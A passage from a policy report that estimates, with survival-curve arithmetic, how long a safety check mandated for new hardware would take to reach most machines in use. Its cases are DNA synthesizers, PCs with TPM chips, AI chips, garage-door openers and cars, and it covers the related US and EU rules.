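In the early 1980s, the US Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to keep track of universities' research instruments. Its survey covered instruments costing $20,000 or more, according to the National Academies' *Advanced Research Instrumentation and Facilities* (2006). NSF's *Total Stock of Academic Research Instruments Tops $6 Billion in 1993* (1997) counted 61,684 such instruments. Universities had acquired about four in ten of them within the previous four years.

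If the number of instruments was constant and their lifetimes followed the shape-2 curve, that share implies a mean lifetime of just under ten years. If the number was instead growing by 5 percent a year, the mean would be nearly 13 years.

Dividing the instruments' total cost by yearly purchases gives a much shorter lifetime, probably because the purchases include cheaper equipment that the count of instruments leaves out. The instruments had cost $6.3 billion, and NSF's *Characteristics of Science and Engineering Instrumentation in Academic Settings* reports purchases of $1.2 billion in 1993, which suggests a lifetime of five years. At that rate, universities would have spent three quarters of the instruments' total cost in four years, which is hard to reconcile with their having acquired only four in ten of the instruments in that time.

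NSF also reports that equipment two or three years old was often obsolete for cutting-edge research. Most of the instruments in use were older than that, so scientists evidently kept working with obsolete ones, and money may have been the reason. Crowley and Vaughn's *Instrumentation Needs of Research Universities* draws on visits to sixteen universities and fifteen government and commercial laboratories, and on more than 700 interviews. It concludes that the quality of university instruments had seriously deteriorated.

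NIH, the American medical research agency, paid for 1,352 shared instruments between 1982 and 1992 and then surveyed the scientists who used them. This put it in a good position to measure a survival curve, but the oldest instruments were only 11 years old at the time, so the survey could not show how long the durable ones would last.

Later data are sparse. For their 2006 report, the National Academies asked more than 300 universities about their most advanced instruments, and 51 replied. The committee treated the answers only as examples. The 1993 survey is a better guide to the whole stock of instruments, but it is more than thirty years old.

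### Hospital scanners

Hospital scanners have more recent age data, mostly from COCIR, the European trade association for scanner manufacturers. *Age Profile & Density Medical Imaging Equipment* (2023) sets out COCIR's "golden rules" for a healthy stock of scanners: at least 60 percent should be less than five years old, no more than 30 percent should be six to ten, and no more than 10 percent should be older. A fleet of constant size with a mean lifetime of 7.5 years on the shape-2 curve would have almost exactly that mix.

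Hospitals keep some scanners for more than ten years. In 2019, about 20 percent of European imaging equipment was over that age, including about 2,900 CT scanners, according to AuntMinnie's *COCIR restates need to replace old imaging equipment* (2019). In Canada, only 33.5 percent of CT and MRI scanners were five years old or less, according to AuntMinnie's *National funds needed to update imaging equipment in Canada*. CDA-AMC, Canada's health technology agency, explains in *The Age of Imaging Equipment in Canada* (2021) that such machines are expensive to install and maintain, so hospitals use some of them beyond their optimal life.

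The last column below gives the mean lifetime each figure would imply if the fleet stayed the same size and followed the shape-2 curve. If the fleet is growing, the true mean lifetimes would be higher.

| Equipment | Published figure | Implied mean lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| COCIR's target | 60% under five years old | 7–8 |
| US research instruments, 1993 | About 40% acquired in four years | 10 |
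| European imaging equipment, 2019 | About 20% over ten years old | 10 |
| Canadian CT and MRI scanners | 33.5% aged five or less | 14 |
| US MRI scanners, 2010 | Average age 8.7 | 14 |
| US MRI scanners, 2013 | Average age 11.4 | 18 |

The two American MRI figures in Ridley's *MRI scanner installed base is long in the tooth* can't both be right unless hospitals almost stopped buying scanners. They show the average age of scanners rising 2.7 years in three years. Unless owners scrap their newer machines first, a fleet's average age can rise by at most one year per year, and it rises that fast only if nobody installs a new machine. The market research firm behind the figures points to a burst of installations from 2002 to 2004, which would explain a rise but not such a steep one. A change in which hospitals answered the survey seems more likely.

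COCIR's members sell replacements, so they gain from a low target and from alarm about old machines. COCIR's *Radiotherapy Age Profile & Density* (2025) calls the share of European equipment over ten years old "alarmingly high". The target is a poor guide to turnover, because using it as the real lifetime gives 95 percent coverage after 12 years, while using the Canadian figure gives 23 years.

Accounting lives are also a poor measure of how long instruments stay in use. Hospitals choose in advance how many years to spread a scanner's cost over, and the scanner still works when its book value reaches zero.

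### Second owners and old software

Suppose a research group buys a microscope, uses it for six years and gives it to a teaching laboratory, which keeps it for seven. A dealer then sells it abroad, where it runs for another five. Its service lifetime is 18 years, but a survey of research instruments would probably record only the first six, and a survey of one country's laboratories only the first 13.

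COCIR's age profiles also exclude scanners that have left Europe. The trade in used scanners is large enough to matter, though its size is uncertain. GII Research's *Used Medical Imaging Equipment Market*, a commercial market report, values it at $465 million in 2025 but doesn't give the number of machines. If second-hand instruments last nearly as long as second-hand machinery did in the Japanese asset survey, the lifetimes in the table are too short to apply to a check meant to stop misuse anywhere in the world.

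Hardware also outlasts the software written for it. 24x7's *COCIR Aging Medical Imaging Technology Undermining Patient Safety* reports that European hospitals were still using about 3,000 CT scanners, a quarter of the total, that could no longer take the latest upgrades, including some that reduce patients' radiation dose. Many laboratory instruments have a related problem because they depend on an attached computer. When the operating system loses support and the instrument's software won't run on a newer one, laboratories often disconnect the computer from the network and keep using the instrument.

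A hardware safety check therefore needs support long after it is fitted at the factory. A synthesizer that checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences needs a current list, and the manufacturer may stop supplying updates (or go out of business) long before the machine wears out. If the synthesizer kept using an old list, it would still count towards coverage but would protect less each year. If it stopped working instead, its owner would lose an otherwise usable instrument.

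### What is known about DNA synthesizers

A DNA synthesizer builds a strand by adding one nucleotide, or chemical letter, at a time. Benchtop models fit on an ordinary laboratory workbench. One of them, the SYNTAX System, was designed to make 96 short strands at once in as little as six hours, after less than 15 minutes of setup (Li, 2021, *DNA Script advances evaluation program for the SYNTAX System*).

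Most scientists have not needed a benchtop DNA synthesizer. NTI (2023), a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security charity, found that central suppliers made nearly all synthetic DNA and screened both their customers and their orders. The age of a supplier's machines hardly matters, because screening incoming orders covers every synthesizer the company owns. Users enter their orders directly into a benchtop machine, so the check has to be in the machine or in a system it must query.

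The number of benchtop synthesizers is unclear. A Federal Register (2023) notice calls them "increasingly common in modern laboratories" without giving a number. DIResearch's *Global DNA Synthesizer Competitive Landscape* (2025), another commercial report, estimates sales of all DNA synthesizers at $267 million in 2025. That would be about 5,300 machines at an average price of $50,000, or about 1,300 at $200,000. Both prices are illustrative, and the sales figure may include large industrial models.

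Their lifetime is even less certain. Li describes SYNTAX as the first benchtop machine to use enzymes instead of the older chemical process, and ten organisations were still testing it in June 2021. The oldest machines of that type are therefore only about five years old, which is too new to show how long they can last. The average age of those already scrapped would greatly underestimate the type's lifetime, as it did for the first retired Airbus A320s.

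The best available guess is that synthesizers last about as long as other instruments. If the number in use stayed constant, the check would therefore again take 16 to 23 years to reach 95 percent of them. If sales grew by 7.5 percent a year, the rate DIResearch forecasts for the market's value, it would take 13 to 17 years, but 13 to 19 percent of the machines in use at the start would still be working without the check at that point.

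### The rules in late 2026

Governments have been slow to require any screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins with the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and describes a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. The guidance that American officials issued in 2023 was still voluntary (ASPR, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

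A 2024 framework went further by attaching conditions to federal research money. It would have asked manufacturers to build screening into benchtop machines from 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024). But in May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized the uncertainty this created about the framework's status.

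The replacement policy came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. A benchtop machine from such a supplier must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

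The policy takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the date in the old framework. If every new machine complied from then on and the fleet stayed the same size, coverage would reach 95 percent between 2043 and 2051.

The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories or suppliers that serve only them, so some new machines do not have to comply. If sales are constant, coverage cannot rise above the share of new machines that have the check. If that share were 70 percent and machines lasted ten years on average, coverage would be 55 percent after ten years and would level off at 70 percent.

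*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University as warning that the policy applies only to newly made synthesizers, while many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require them to.

Two bills in Congress would cover the whole American market. The Senate bill, S. 3741, applies to anyone who produces, distributes or sells synthesis equipment to people in the United States, which includes resellers, according to Congress Docket. If the final rules required resellers to meet the same standard for used equipment, an old synthesizer would need the check when a dealer sold it, but not while it stayed with its owner. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in its next term, with binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year.

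GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks legislators to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and of the equipment that makes it. Screening an equipment order checks the buyer once, but the synthesizer may then run for 15 years and change hands. Screening each synthesis job would continue for as long as the machine is used.

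Britain's DSIT has issued *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, but such guidance does not change machines already in laboratories. The European Commission has proposed a regulation on biotechnology, which ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, cites in its summary of a screening bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand that parallel the American one. None of these efforts is known to require owners to retrofit or give up the synthesizers they have.

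Hopkins thinks American requirements may spread by themselves, because foreign companies will adopt screening to keep selling in the United States. A congressional commission on biotechnology feared instead that an American law on its own would drive customers and suppliers to countries without one (NSCEB, 2024). Hopkins's view seems more plausible for benchtop machines, since a manufacturer would probably rather build one version than two. But buyers who object to the check would then have a reason to look for a manufacturer that doesn't sell in America.

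The share of suppliers that screen can grow much faster than the share of machines that have the safety check. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 goal for more than 80 percent of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen orders and customers. Even if every synthesizer sold from October 2027 had the check, only a fifth to a third of those in use would have it at the end of 2030, assuming the total number in use stayed constant.

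### Omohundro's case for a simple control

Omohundro accepts that no AI can yet tell reliably whether a DNA sequence is harmful. He argues that synthesizers need a control at "a much simpler and lower level". Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already need a committee's permission for risky work, and he wants at least that much control over synthesizers on the open market. A governing body would sign each sequence it considered safe, and the machine would not make any sequence without a valid signature.

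The American policy has adopted much of this design. The machine blocks jobs by default, and somebody else decides which to allow. The main difference is that a screener looks for sequences linked to known dangers and lets the rest through, while Omohundro's governing body would have to approve a sequence before anyone could make it. His version is stricter but would take far more work. According to 王, the biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt already expects the American policy to add hugely to the workload of institutions' biosafety officers.

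The policy may also fall short of Omohundro's demand for tamper-resistant hardware. In 2024, NSCEB found no standards for the physical security of synthesis machines. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, from the American policy institute IFP, calls for security certification. Without a standard, two machines could both count as having the check even if one were much harder to tamper with.

Omohundro's argument is about what a synthesizer should do, and a simpler check is easier to design and probably cheaper. It might also make a retrofit feasible on some models. But it doesn't make existing machines wear out sooner, so under a mandate that covers only new machines, a simple signature check would spread through the fleet no faster than a full mathematical proof.

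The machines now in laboratories may be less dangerous than their number suggests. IFP thinks it would be very challenging to make a viral genome with today's benchtop devices. It is more worried about future devices that can make whole genes, and expects rapid advances from better enzymes, automation and demand created by computational tools. If the check becomes compulsory for new machines before those devices go on sale, it would cover the dangerous models from the first one sold, and the older machines would matter much less.

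The rule's start date therefore matters more than the age of existing machines. If synthesizers that can make gene-length DNA arrive before the rule covers every buyer, those sold without the checks will be both new and capable. Half of those sold in the summer of 2027 would still be running in 2037 if synthesizers last ten years on average, and in 2041 if they last fifteen.

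## How quickly are phones, computers, AI chips and household machines replaced?

A smartphone usually stays with its first owner for two or three years and remains in use for about five or six. Office computers last about eight years, and large household appliances more than twelve. AI chips may last three to six years, but companies are adding them so fast that 95 percent of AI computing power would carry a new check within about three years, whether the chips last three years or six.

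Phones and laptops can do little physical harm by themselves, but there are far better records of them than of DNA synthesizers. Computers and garage-door openers have also faced requirements similar to the proposed mandate. Microsoft required a security chip to run Windows 11, and American law has required every new garage-door opener since 1993 to have a check against trapping people.

### How long a phone lasts

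Published lifetimes for smartphones and other "hi-tech" household devices range from under two years to over six. Systems Change Lab, which tracks environmental indicators, cites a European study that put the actual lifetime of smartphones at 1.8 years, although buyers wanted 5.2. Phones in Switzerland last an estimated two to three years, according to The Swiss Times' *Lack of sustainability in smartphones and co. impacts the environment*. The European Environment Agency reported in 2024 that "hi-tech" household devices lasted 6 years and 5 months in 2023, up from 5 years and 8 months in 2019, mainly because people were using smartphones and tablets for longer.

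The short figures look like replacement cycles, whereas the EEA means the service lifetime. It warns that people sometimes mistake one for the other.

The average European household buys a mobile phone every 2.5 years, according to the EEA, but the average phone lasts longer than that because most households have more than one. If a household keeps two in use and buys one every 2.5 years, each phone lasts five years on average.

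The longer EEA figure has weaknesses too. It comes from surveys of members of consumer organisations in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, who may choose durable products or look after them unusually well. It also averages phones with other devices. Still, the household calculation gives a similar answer, so five to six and a half years is a reasonable range for a phone's lifetime. On the shape-2 curve, a check in every new phone would then take 8 to 10 years to reach 95 percent of phones in use, compared with less than four years if the lifetime were 2.5 years.

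Phones will probably last longer in future. People in the EEA's surveys often replaced working hi-tech devices because the software was out of date. Google and Samsung now promise seven years of updates for their leading phones, which removes one reason to replace a phone that still works. Each extra year of average life would delay 95 percent coverage by about a year and a half.

In a Swiss government survey, 48 percent of internet users said they left their old smartphone in a drawer, and 44 percent did the same with laptops and tablets. Only a quarter kept their old desktop computers at home. A separate survey of 1,505 people, described in Swissinfo's *Swiss households teeming with unused electronics*, found that 40 percent had an old phone at home that still worked, which would be over three million phones nationwide.

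Storage can distort a lifetime estimate as much as resale does. Suppose the first owner uses a phone for three years, a relative uses it for two more, and it then spends four years in a drawer. Its service lifetime is five years, but a survey of buyers would record three and a recycling centre would record nine.

### The security chip that Windows 11 required

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component that stores cryptographic keys and can keep them from leaving it. Some are separate chips, while others are part of a larger chip or run as protected software on the main processor.

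Microsoft introduced its TPM 2.0 requirement in two steps. From 28 July 2016, according to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*, manufacturers had to include TPM 2.0 in every new model of Windows PC and switch it on. This was a new-production mandate, imposed by a private company, that exempted models already on sale until they had a major hardware update. Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires TPM 2.0 and a fairly recent processor. Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025, which gave people with older PCs a reason to replace them.

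A TPM does much less than the checks that AI safety researchers propose. Microsoft calls TPMs passive, because they only receive commands and return responses, and a PC without one still works. The Windows case therefore shows how fast a hardware requirement can spread, but it is little evidence of how well hardware can block an action.

Lansweeper, whose software keeps inventories of business computers, found that about 53 percent of workstations met the TPM requirement when Windows 11 came out, according to CRN's *Windows 11 Requirements Too High For Most Workstations*. Two years later, Lansweeper found that 74.8 percent of a sample drawn from about 33 million Windows devices met it.

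If we count from July 2016 and use the shape-2 curve, the 2021 result implies a mean lifetime of nine years and the 2023 result implies eight. Both estimates are probably a little high, because manufacturers could keep selling exempted models after 2016 and Lansweeper counted a PC as failing if it had a TPM that was switched off. They still agree well with the records of discarded computers from Japan and the Netherlands, which gave 7.1 and 9 years.

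Lansweeper noticed that the share of PCs meeting the requirements was rising by about ten percentage points a year, and calculated that in theory every device could be compatible by 2026. Under the coverage formula, however, the rise should slow over time. With a mean lifetime of eight or nine years, 84 to 88 percent of PCs would have TPM 2.0 by July 2026, and the share would not reach 95 percent until 2029 or 2030.

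For business computers, Lansweeper's straight line seems to have been more accurate. Libeer (2026) reports in *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* that 16.9 percent of business PCs were still running Windows 10 in July 2026, but only 2.8 percent of those, or about 0.5 percent of all business PCs, had hardware that couldn't run Windows 11. Even if none of the PCs on versions older than Windows 10 could run Windows 11, the total would be only 2 or 3 percent.

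The end of support probably made firms scrap old PCs early, which is one way coverage can exceed the formula's estimate. But it may not explain the whole difference. Microsoft lets people manually install Windows 11 on processors it doesn't officially support, so some computers now running it would fail the official test. The businesses in the 2026 sample may also differ from those in earlier samples.

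Estimates for all PCs are much less reassuring. According to heise online's *Windows 10*, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, told investors in November 2025 that about 500 million of the world's 1.5 billion PCs could not run Windows 11. He said another 500 million could run it but had not yet been upgraded. Clarke described the first group as four years old. That age can't be typical, because a four-year-old PC dated from 2021, five years after TPM 2.0 became compulsory in new models. His figures are also less reliable because he was speaking from memory and Dell sells replacement PCs.

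The software company ControlUp estimated in 2025 that around a quarter of the PCs still on Windows 10 would need replacing, according to Windows Central's *Half of Windows PCs are still yet to upgrade to Windows 11*. If half of all PCs had yet to upgrade, that would be about one PC in eight. An earlier ControlUp sample of more than 750,000 business devices, reported by IT Brief UK, implies about one in eleven. Dell's figure of one in three is hard to reconcile with either, although home users and small firms in poorer countries may keep old PCs longer than ControlUp's customers do.

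### One year after the deadline

StatCounter estimates each Windows version's share from website visits, so its figures include home computers and give more weight to PCs that people use a lot online. Its figures for July 2025 and July 2026 come from DoNews' *Win11全球桌面市占率达68.93%居首* (2026), and those for the following three months come from WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) and *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026). For business PCs, the table uses figures from Libeer and from Dochy's *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (2025), which draws on data from more than 8 million devices.

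| Date | Windows 10, all PCs (StatCounter) | Windows 10, business PCs (Lansweeper) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 43% | About 50% |
| September 2025 | – | At most 40% |
| June 2026 | – | 19% |
| July 2026 | 30% | 17% |
| August 2026 | 30% | – |
| September 2026 | 28% | – |
| October 2026 | 25% | – |

Neither series is exact. StatCounter shows Windows 10 gaining 1.7 percentage points in July 2026, though few people can have been switching back to it. The Lansweeper reports disagree slightly about autumn 2025. Dochy puts Windows 10 at 40 percent or less, while Libeer puts it in the low to mid 40s a month later, when support ended. But other evidence supports the overall picture. According to Windows Latest (2026), HP told investors in May 2026 that at least three in ten of its PCs still in use ran Windows 10.

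Most of the switch must have come from installing new software on existing PCs. The business share fell by about 25 percentage points in the nine months after support ended, while ordinary replacement of machines that last eight years would renew only about 9% of the fleet in that time. The upgrade could happen quickly because manufacturers had been fitting the chip since 2016. If they had started in 2021, far more owners would have needed a new PC.

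Many of the remaining Windows 10 machines could run Windows 11 but haven't been upgraded. In healthcare and pharmaceuticals, 23 percent of PCs still ran Windows 10 in July 2026, but only 1.1 percent of those had hardware unsuitable for Windows 11. Retail and consumer businesses had almost the same share of PCs on Windows 10, but 7.8 percent of those could not upgrade, partly because many are tills and other special-purpose machines.

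Microsoft also softened its deadline by offering home users security updates for Windows 10 until 12 October 2027. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* lists three ways to enrol: paying $30 once, redeeming 1,000 points from the company's rewards scheme, or syncing the PC's settings, which is free. One enrolment covers up to ten PCs. The scheme was originally due to end in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* reports that Microsoft added the second year by editing a support page, without an announcement. Businesses can buy extended updates separately.

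Extended Windows 10 updates protect people who can't afford a new PC, but they also weaken the reason to buy one. Most remaining Windows 10 users seem to have signed up. Windows Latest reports that about 17 percent of PCs were on Windows 10, and that about 14 percent of all PCs were on Windows 10 with the extended updates. PC sales in the third quarter of 2026 were also more than 20 percent lower than a year earlier, and WinFuture expects this to slow the move away from Windows 10 for people whose hardware is too old to upgrade.

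### How long AI chips last

Most of the evidence on how long AI chips last comes from the useful lives that companies assign them in their accounts. Alphabet uses six years for its servers. Meta raised its figure to five and a half years in 2025. Amazon cut its figure for some of its servers from six years to five that same year, because AI technology was changing faster.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their computing equipment lasts. Burry argued that accounting lives longer than two or three years make no sense because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, releases new products that often. The assumed lifetime matters to shareholders because a company that buys $60 billion of chips records a cost of $10 billion a year over six years, but $20 billion a year over three.

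How quickly better products come out is a poor guide to how long owners keep using the ones they have. Nvidia's H100 was its leading AI chip in 2023. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Buyers had moved on to newer chips, but the H100s they already owned could still be running. A company may move an old chip from training new models to answering users' questions, or sell it to a smaller firm.

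Breakdowns don't seem to force owners to retire AI chips after three years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and roughly half came from the GPUs or their memory. Even if each of those GPU and memory faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 8 or 9 percent of its chips a year, which implies a mean lifetime of 11 or 12 years if the risk stayed constant. The chips were fairly new, though, and could fail more often as they age. Still, owners will probably retire most chips well before they break, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and space.

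Three to six years is a sensible range for the mean, though resale could push it higher.

### Why growth matters more than lifetime

Companies have been adding computing power so quickly that assuming AI chips last three years rather than six makes little difference to the date of 95 percent coverage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It also found that the total stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025.

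These figures fit the version of the coverage formula with a growth term, which the aircraft chapter applied to airliners. Here the growth rate g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.92 a year, compared with 0.03 for airliners. On the shape-2 curve, the formula gives the following results for computing power.

| Mean lifetime | Growth in additions | Years to 50% | Years to 95% | Original unchecked power still in use at 95% |
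|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | None | 1.6 | 4.7 | 5% |
| 3 years | 2.5 times a year | 0.6 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 6 years | None | 3.2 | 9.4 | 5% |
| 6 years | 2.5 times a year | 0.7 | 2.9 | 73% |

If every AI chip sold from January 2027 had the check and growth continued, 95 percent of computing power would have it by mid-2029 with an average chip lifetime of three years, or by the end of 2029 with an average of six. If the fleet stayed the same size, the longer lifetime would delay the date by nearly five years.

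The last column is less reassuring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by how many H100s it could replace. If a rule had taken effect when the stock was that size, chips equivalent to 7 to 11 million H100s would still be running without the check when coverage reached 95 percent.

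The danger from old chips without safety checks depends on what an attacker needs. If only the largest training projects are dangerous, and they always need huge numbers of the newest chips, the old chips soon stop mattering. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. If a stolen or freely downloadable model could do serious harm on a few hundred old chips, there would be enough old chips to form thousands of groups that size.

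Counting chips instead of computing power also gives a later date, because each generation is more powerful than the last. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their combined computing power doubled. If the number of chips sold doubled every year and each lasted six years on average, coverage would reach 95 percent of chips after 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

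This growth may not last. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, much faster than they do now, and limited electricity or nervous investors could slow growth further. If sales leveled off on the day the rule took effect, chips that last six years would reach 95 percent coverage in about seven years. That is still sooner than the 9.4 years for a fleet that had never grown, because one year's sales would nearly equal the existing stock.

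### A location check for exported chips

The American proposal closest to a hardware safety check for AI chips is to verify their location. The government restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have moved some there through other countries. A chip could reveal its rough location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

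Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exported them, re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country.

Under that wording, a transaction triggers the requirement, so the bill would reach some chips already sold. If a data centre in Malaysia resold its old H100s to another local company, the sale could count as a transfer and trigger the requirement. The check would not be required for chips the data centre kept, or for chips that never left the United States. Chips that stayed longest with a single owner would therefore be the last to get it.

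A location check is also much weaker than the check Tegmark and Omohundro want. It might show that a chip was in the wrong country, but it would not stop a chip in the right country from running a dangerous program.

### Appliances and garage doors

People replace household machines much more slowly than phones. Large appliances such as refrigerators and washing machines lasted 12 years and 5 months in the EEA's 2023 data, so a check in new ones would take about 19 years to reach 95 percent of those in use. Corded vacuum cleaners last around ten years and coffee machines six and a half.

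Using a machine less can make it last longer. European households ran their washing machines an average of 226 times a year in 1995 and 174 times in 2020. A machine that wears out after 2,000 washes would last almost nine years at the 1995 rate and about eleven and a half at the 2020 rate.

The garage-door opener is a rare household machine that physically blocks a dangerous command. Its motor can close a heavy door on a child, and American safety regulators knew of about 60 children who died this way from 1982 into the 1990s. In 1990 Congress required stronger protection in residential openers made from 1 January 1993.

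Most manufacturers met the requirement with a pair of sensors near the floor, one on each side of the door. One sends a beam of light to the other, and if anything breaks the beam while the door is closing, the door reverses. The opener also checks that the sensors work. If they are missing or broken, it won't close the door automatically, though someone can usually still close it by holding down the wall button. The opener therefore blocks by default, much as Tegmark and Omohundro want, with an override that keeps a person beside the door.

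Some homeowners bypass this check by mounting the garage door opener's two sensors facing each other near the ceiling, where nothing will break the beam. The door then closes even when something is underneath. A count of openers made since 1993 would include these, so it would overstate how many have a working check.

Nobody seems to have measured a survival curve for garage door openers. Installers commonly suggest that they last 10 to 15 years, which is similar to the measured life of large appliances but is only trade advice. Home inspectors still find openers without sensors, so some have lasted more than thirty years, but these findings don't show how many.

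The formula can at least narrow the range. At the end of 2026, 34 years after the rule took effect, about 0.5 percent of openers in use would be older than the rule if the mean lifetime were 15 years on the shape-2 curve, and 3.3 percent if it were 20 years. For every ten million openers in use, that is roughly 45,000 or 330,000 old ones.

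## What makes a real mandate slower than replacement alone?

Congress ordered safer garage-door openers in 1990, and every new one had to comply just over two years later. Most rules of this kind take much longer. Congress ordered an automatic braking standard for cars in 2021, and new cars may not have to meet it until 2031. Owners may also respond to a rule by keeping old machines longer, rushing to buy the last exempt ones or selling old ones abroad. For a check in American cars, realistic delays would push 95 percent coverage from 2055 to 2068. Almost three quarters of that delay comes before any carmaker has to comply.

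### From a law to a binding date

An infrastructure law enacted in November 2021 required the US Department of Transportation to mandate automatic emergency braking in all new passenger vehicles, but left the details to regulators. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed a standard in June 2023 and adopted it in May 2024. The final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, gave most carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply.

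Almost all new cars already brake automatically because of a voluntary industry pledge, but the pledge requires little. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Under the federal standard, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, and it must also avoid pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The standard also bars carmakers from fitting a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, which makes it a closer precedent for a hardware safety check than stability control, which many drivers can switch off.

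The lead time was one of the main disputes. NHTSA had proposed three years for most requirements and four for the rest. Honda, Nissan, Mitsubishi and the carmakers' trade association asked for seven or more, and the association warned that some cars' electronics might not support better sensors. Consumer Reports wanted one year, or two for avoiding pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA chose five years so that manufacturers could make the change when they next redesigned each model, since redesigning outside the normal cycle would have cost far more. Under American law a vehicle safety standard normally takes effect within a year, so NHTSA had to justify the longer wait.

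Carmakers then petitioned for a weaker standard. NHTSA's reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified some tests but kept the 2029 date. It acknowledged that the rule was "technology-forcing", meaning it required better technology than most cars had. To show that carmakers could comply, it cited one test car that was priced below the market average and had met the requirements. The trade association objected that even this car had made contact on at least one run of the hardest test.

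The association sued in January 2025, three days before a new administration froze pending regulations. The court soon put the case on hold while the government reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, or September 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal is open for comment, so the legal deadline is still 2029.

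In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. A safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary.

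The test results from 2024 and 2026 conflict less than the two sides' conclusions do. In 2024 NHTSA cited a test in which the share of vehicles that always avoided a stationary target rose from 10 to 56 percent in one model year. But that test was at 43 mph, and progress at that speed did not guarantee progress at 62 mph or at night.

NHTSA estimated that each model year built to the standard would prevent at least 362 deaths over the vehicles' lifetimes. If the standard works as expected, exempting two more model years would result in about 720 more deaths, or fewer if some carmakers comply early.

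Earlier car rules took a similar time.

| Feature | Law | Final rule | All new vehicles comply | Years from law to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | August 2005 | April 2007 | September 2011 | 6 |
| Rear cameras | February 2008 | April 2014 | May 2018 | 10 |
| Strict automatic braking | November 2021 | May 2024 | September 2029, or 2031 as proposed | 8 or 10 |

Other deadlines are slipping too. NHTSA has postponed new seat-belt warnings to September 2028, from 2026 for front seats and 2027 for rear seats, according to the American law firm Covington (2026). NHTSA has also proposed giving heavy vehicles three more years to meet an updated test of seat-belt anchorages. In July 2026, regulators were still preparing a revised proposal on automatic braking for heavy trucks, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026).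 These cases all come from one country under an administration that wants fewer regulations, so they may exaggerate how often deadlines slip. But a mathematically proven safety check is much further from today's products than better brakes are, so its deadline is more likely to slip.

European laws often set the basic requirements themselves, which avoids a second round of rule-making. The EU adopted its Machinery Regulation in June 2023, and the main duties begin in January 2027, a little over three and a half years later. It adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, and the main duties under that law begin in December 2027, a little over three years later.

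Manufacturers still need technical standards that spell out how to comply. These take six years to develop on average, and the European Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A standard for a new kind of safety check could therefore arrive after the check becomes mandatory. Under the Machinery Regulation, the Commission can write substitute specifications if the standards bodies don't finish in time.

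### Machines already on the market

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) covers much factory equipment, including industrial robots, but not cars, aircraft or most household appliances. It applies from 20 January 2027. Governments may not block the sale of machines that a supplier lawfully placed on the EU market before that date, so dealers can keep selling them second-hand.

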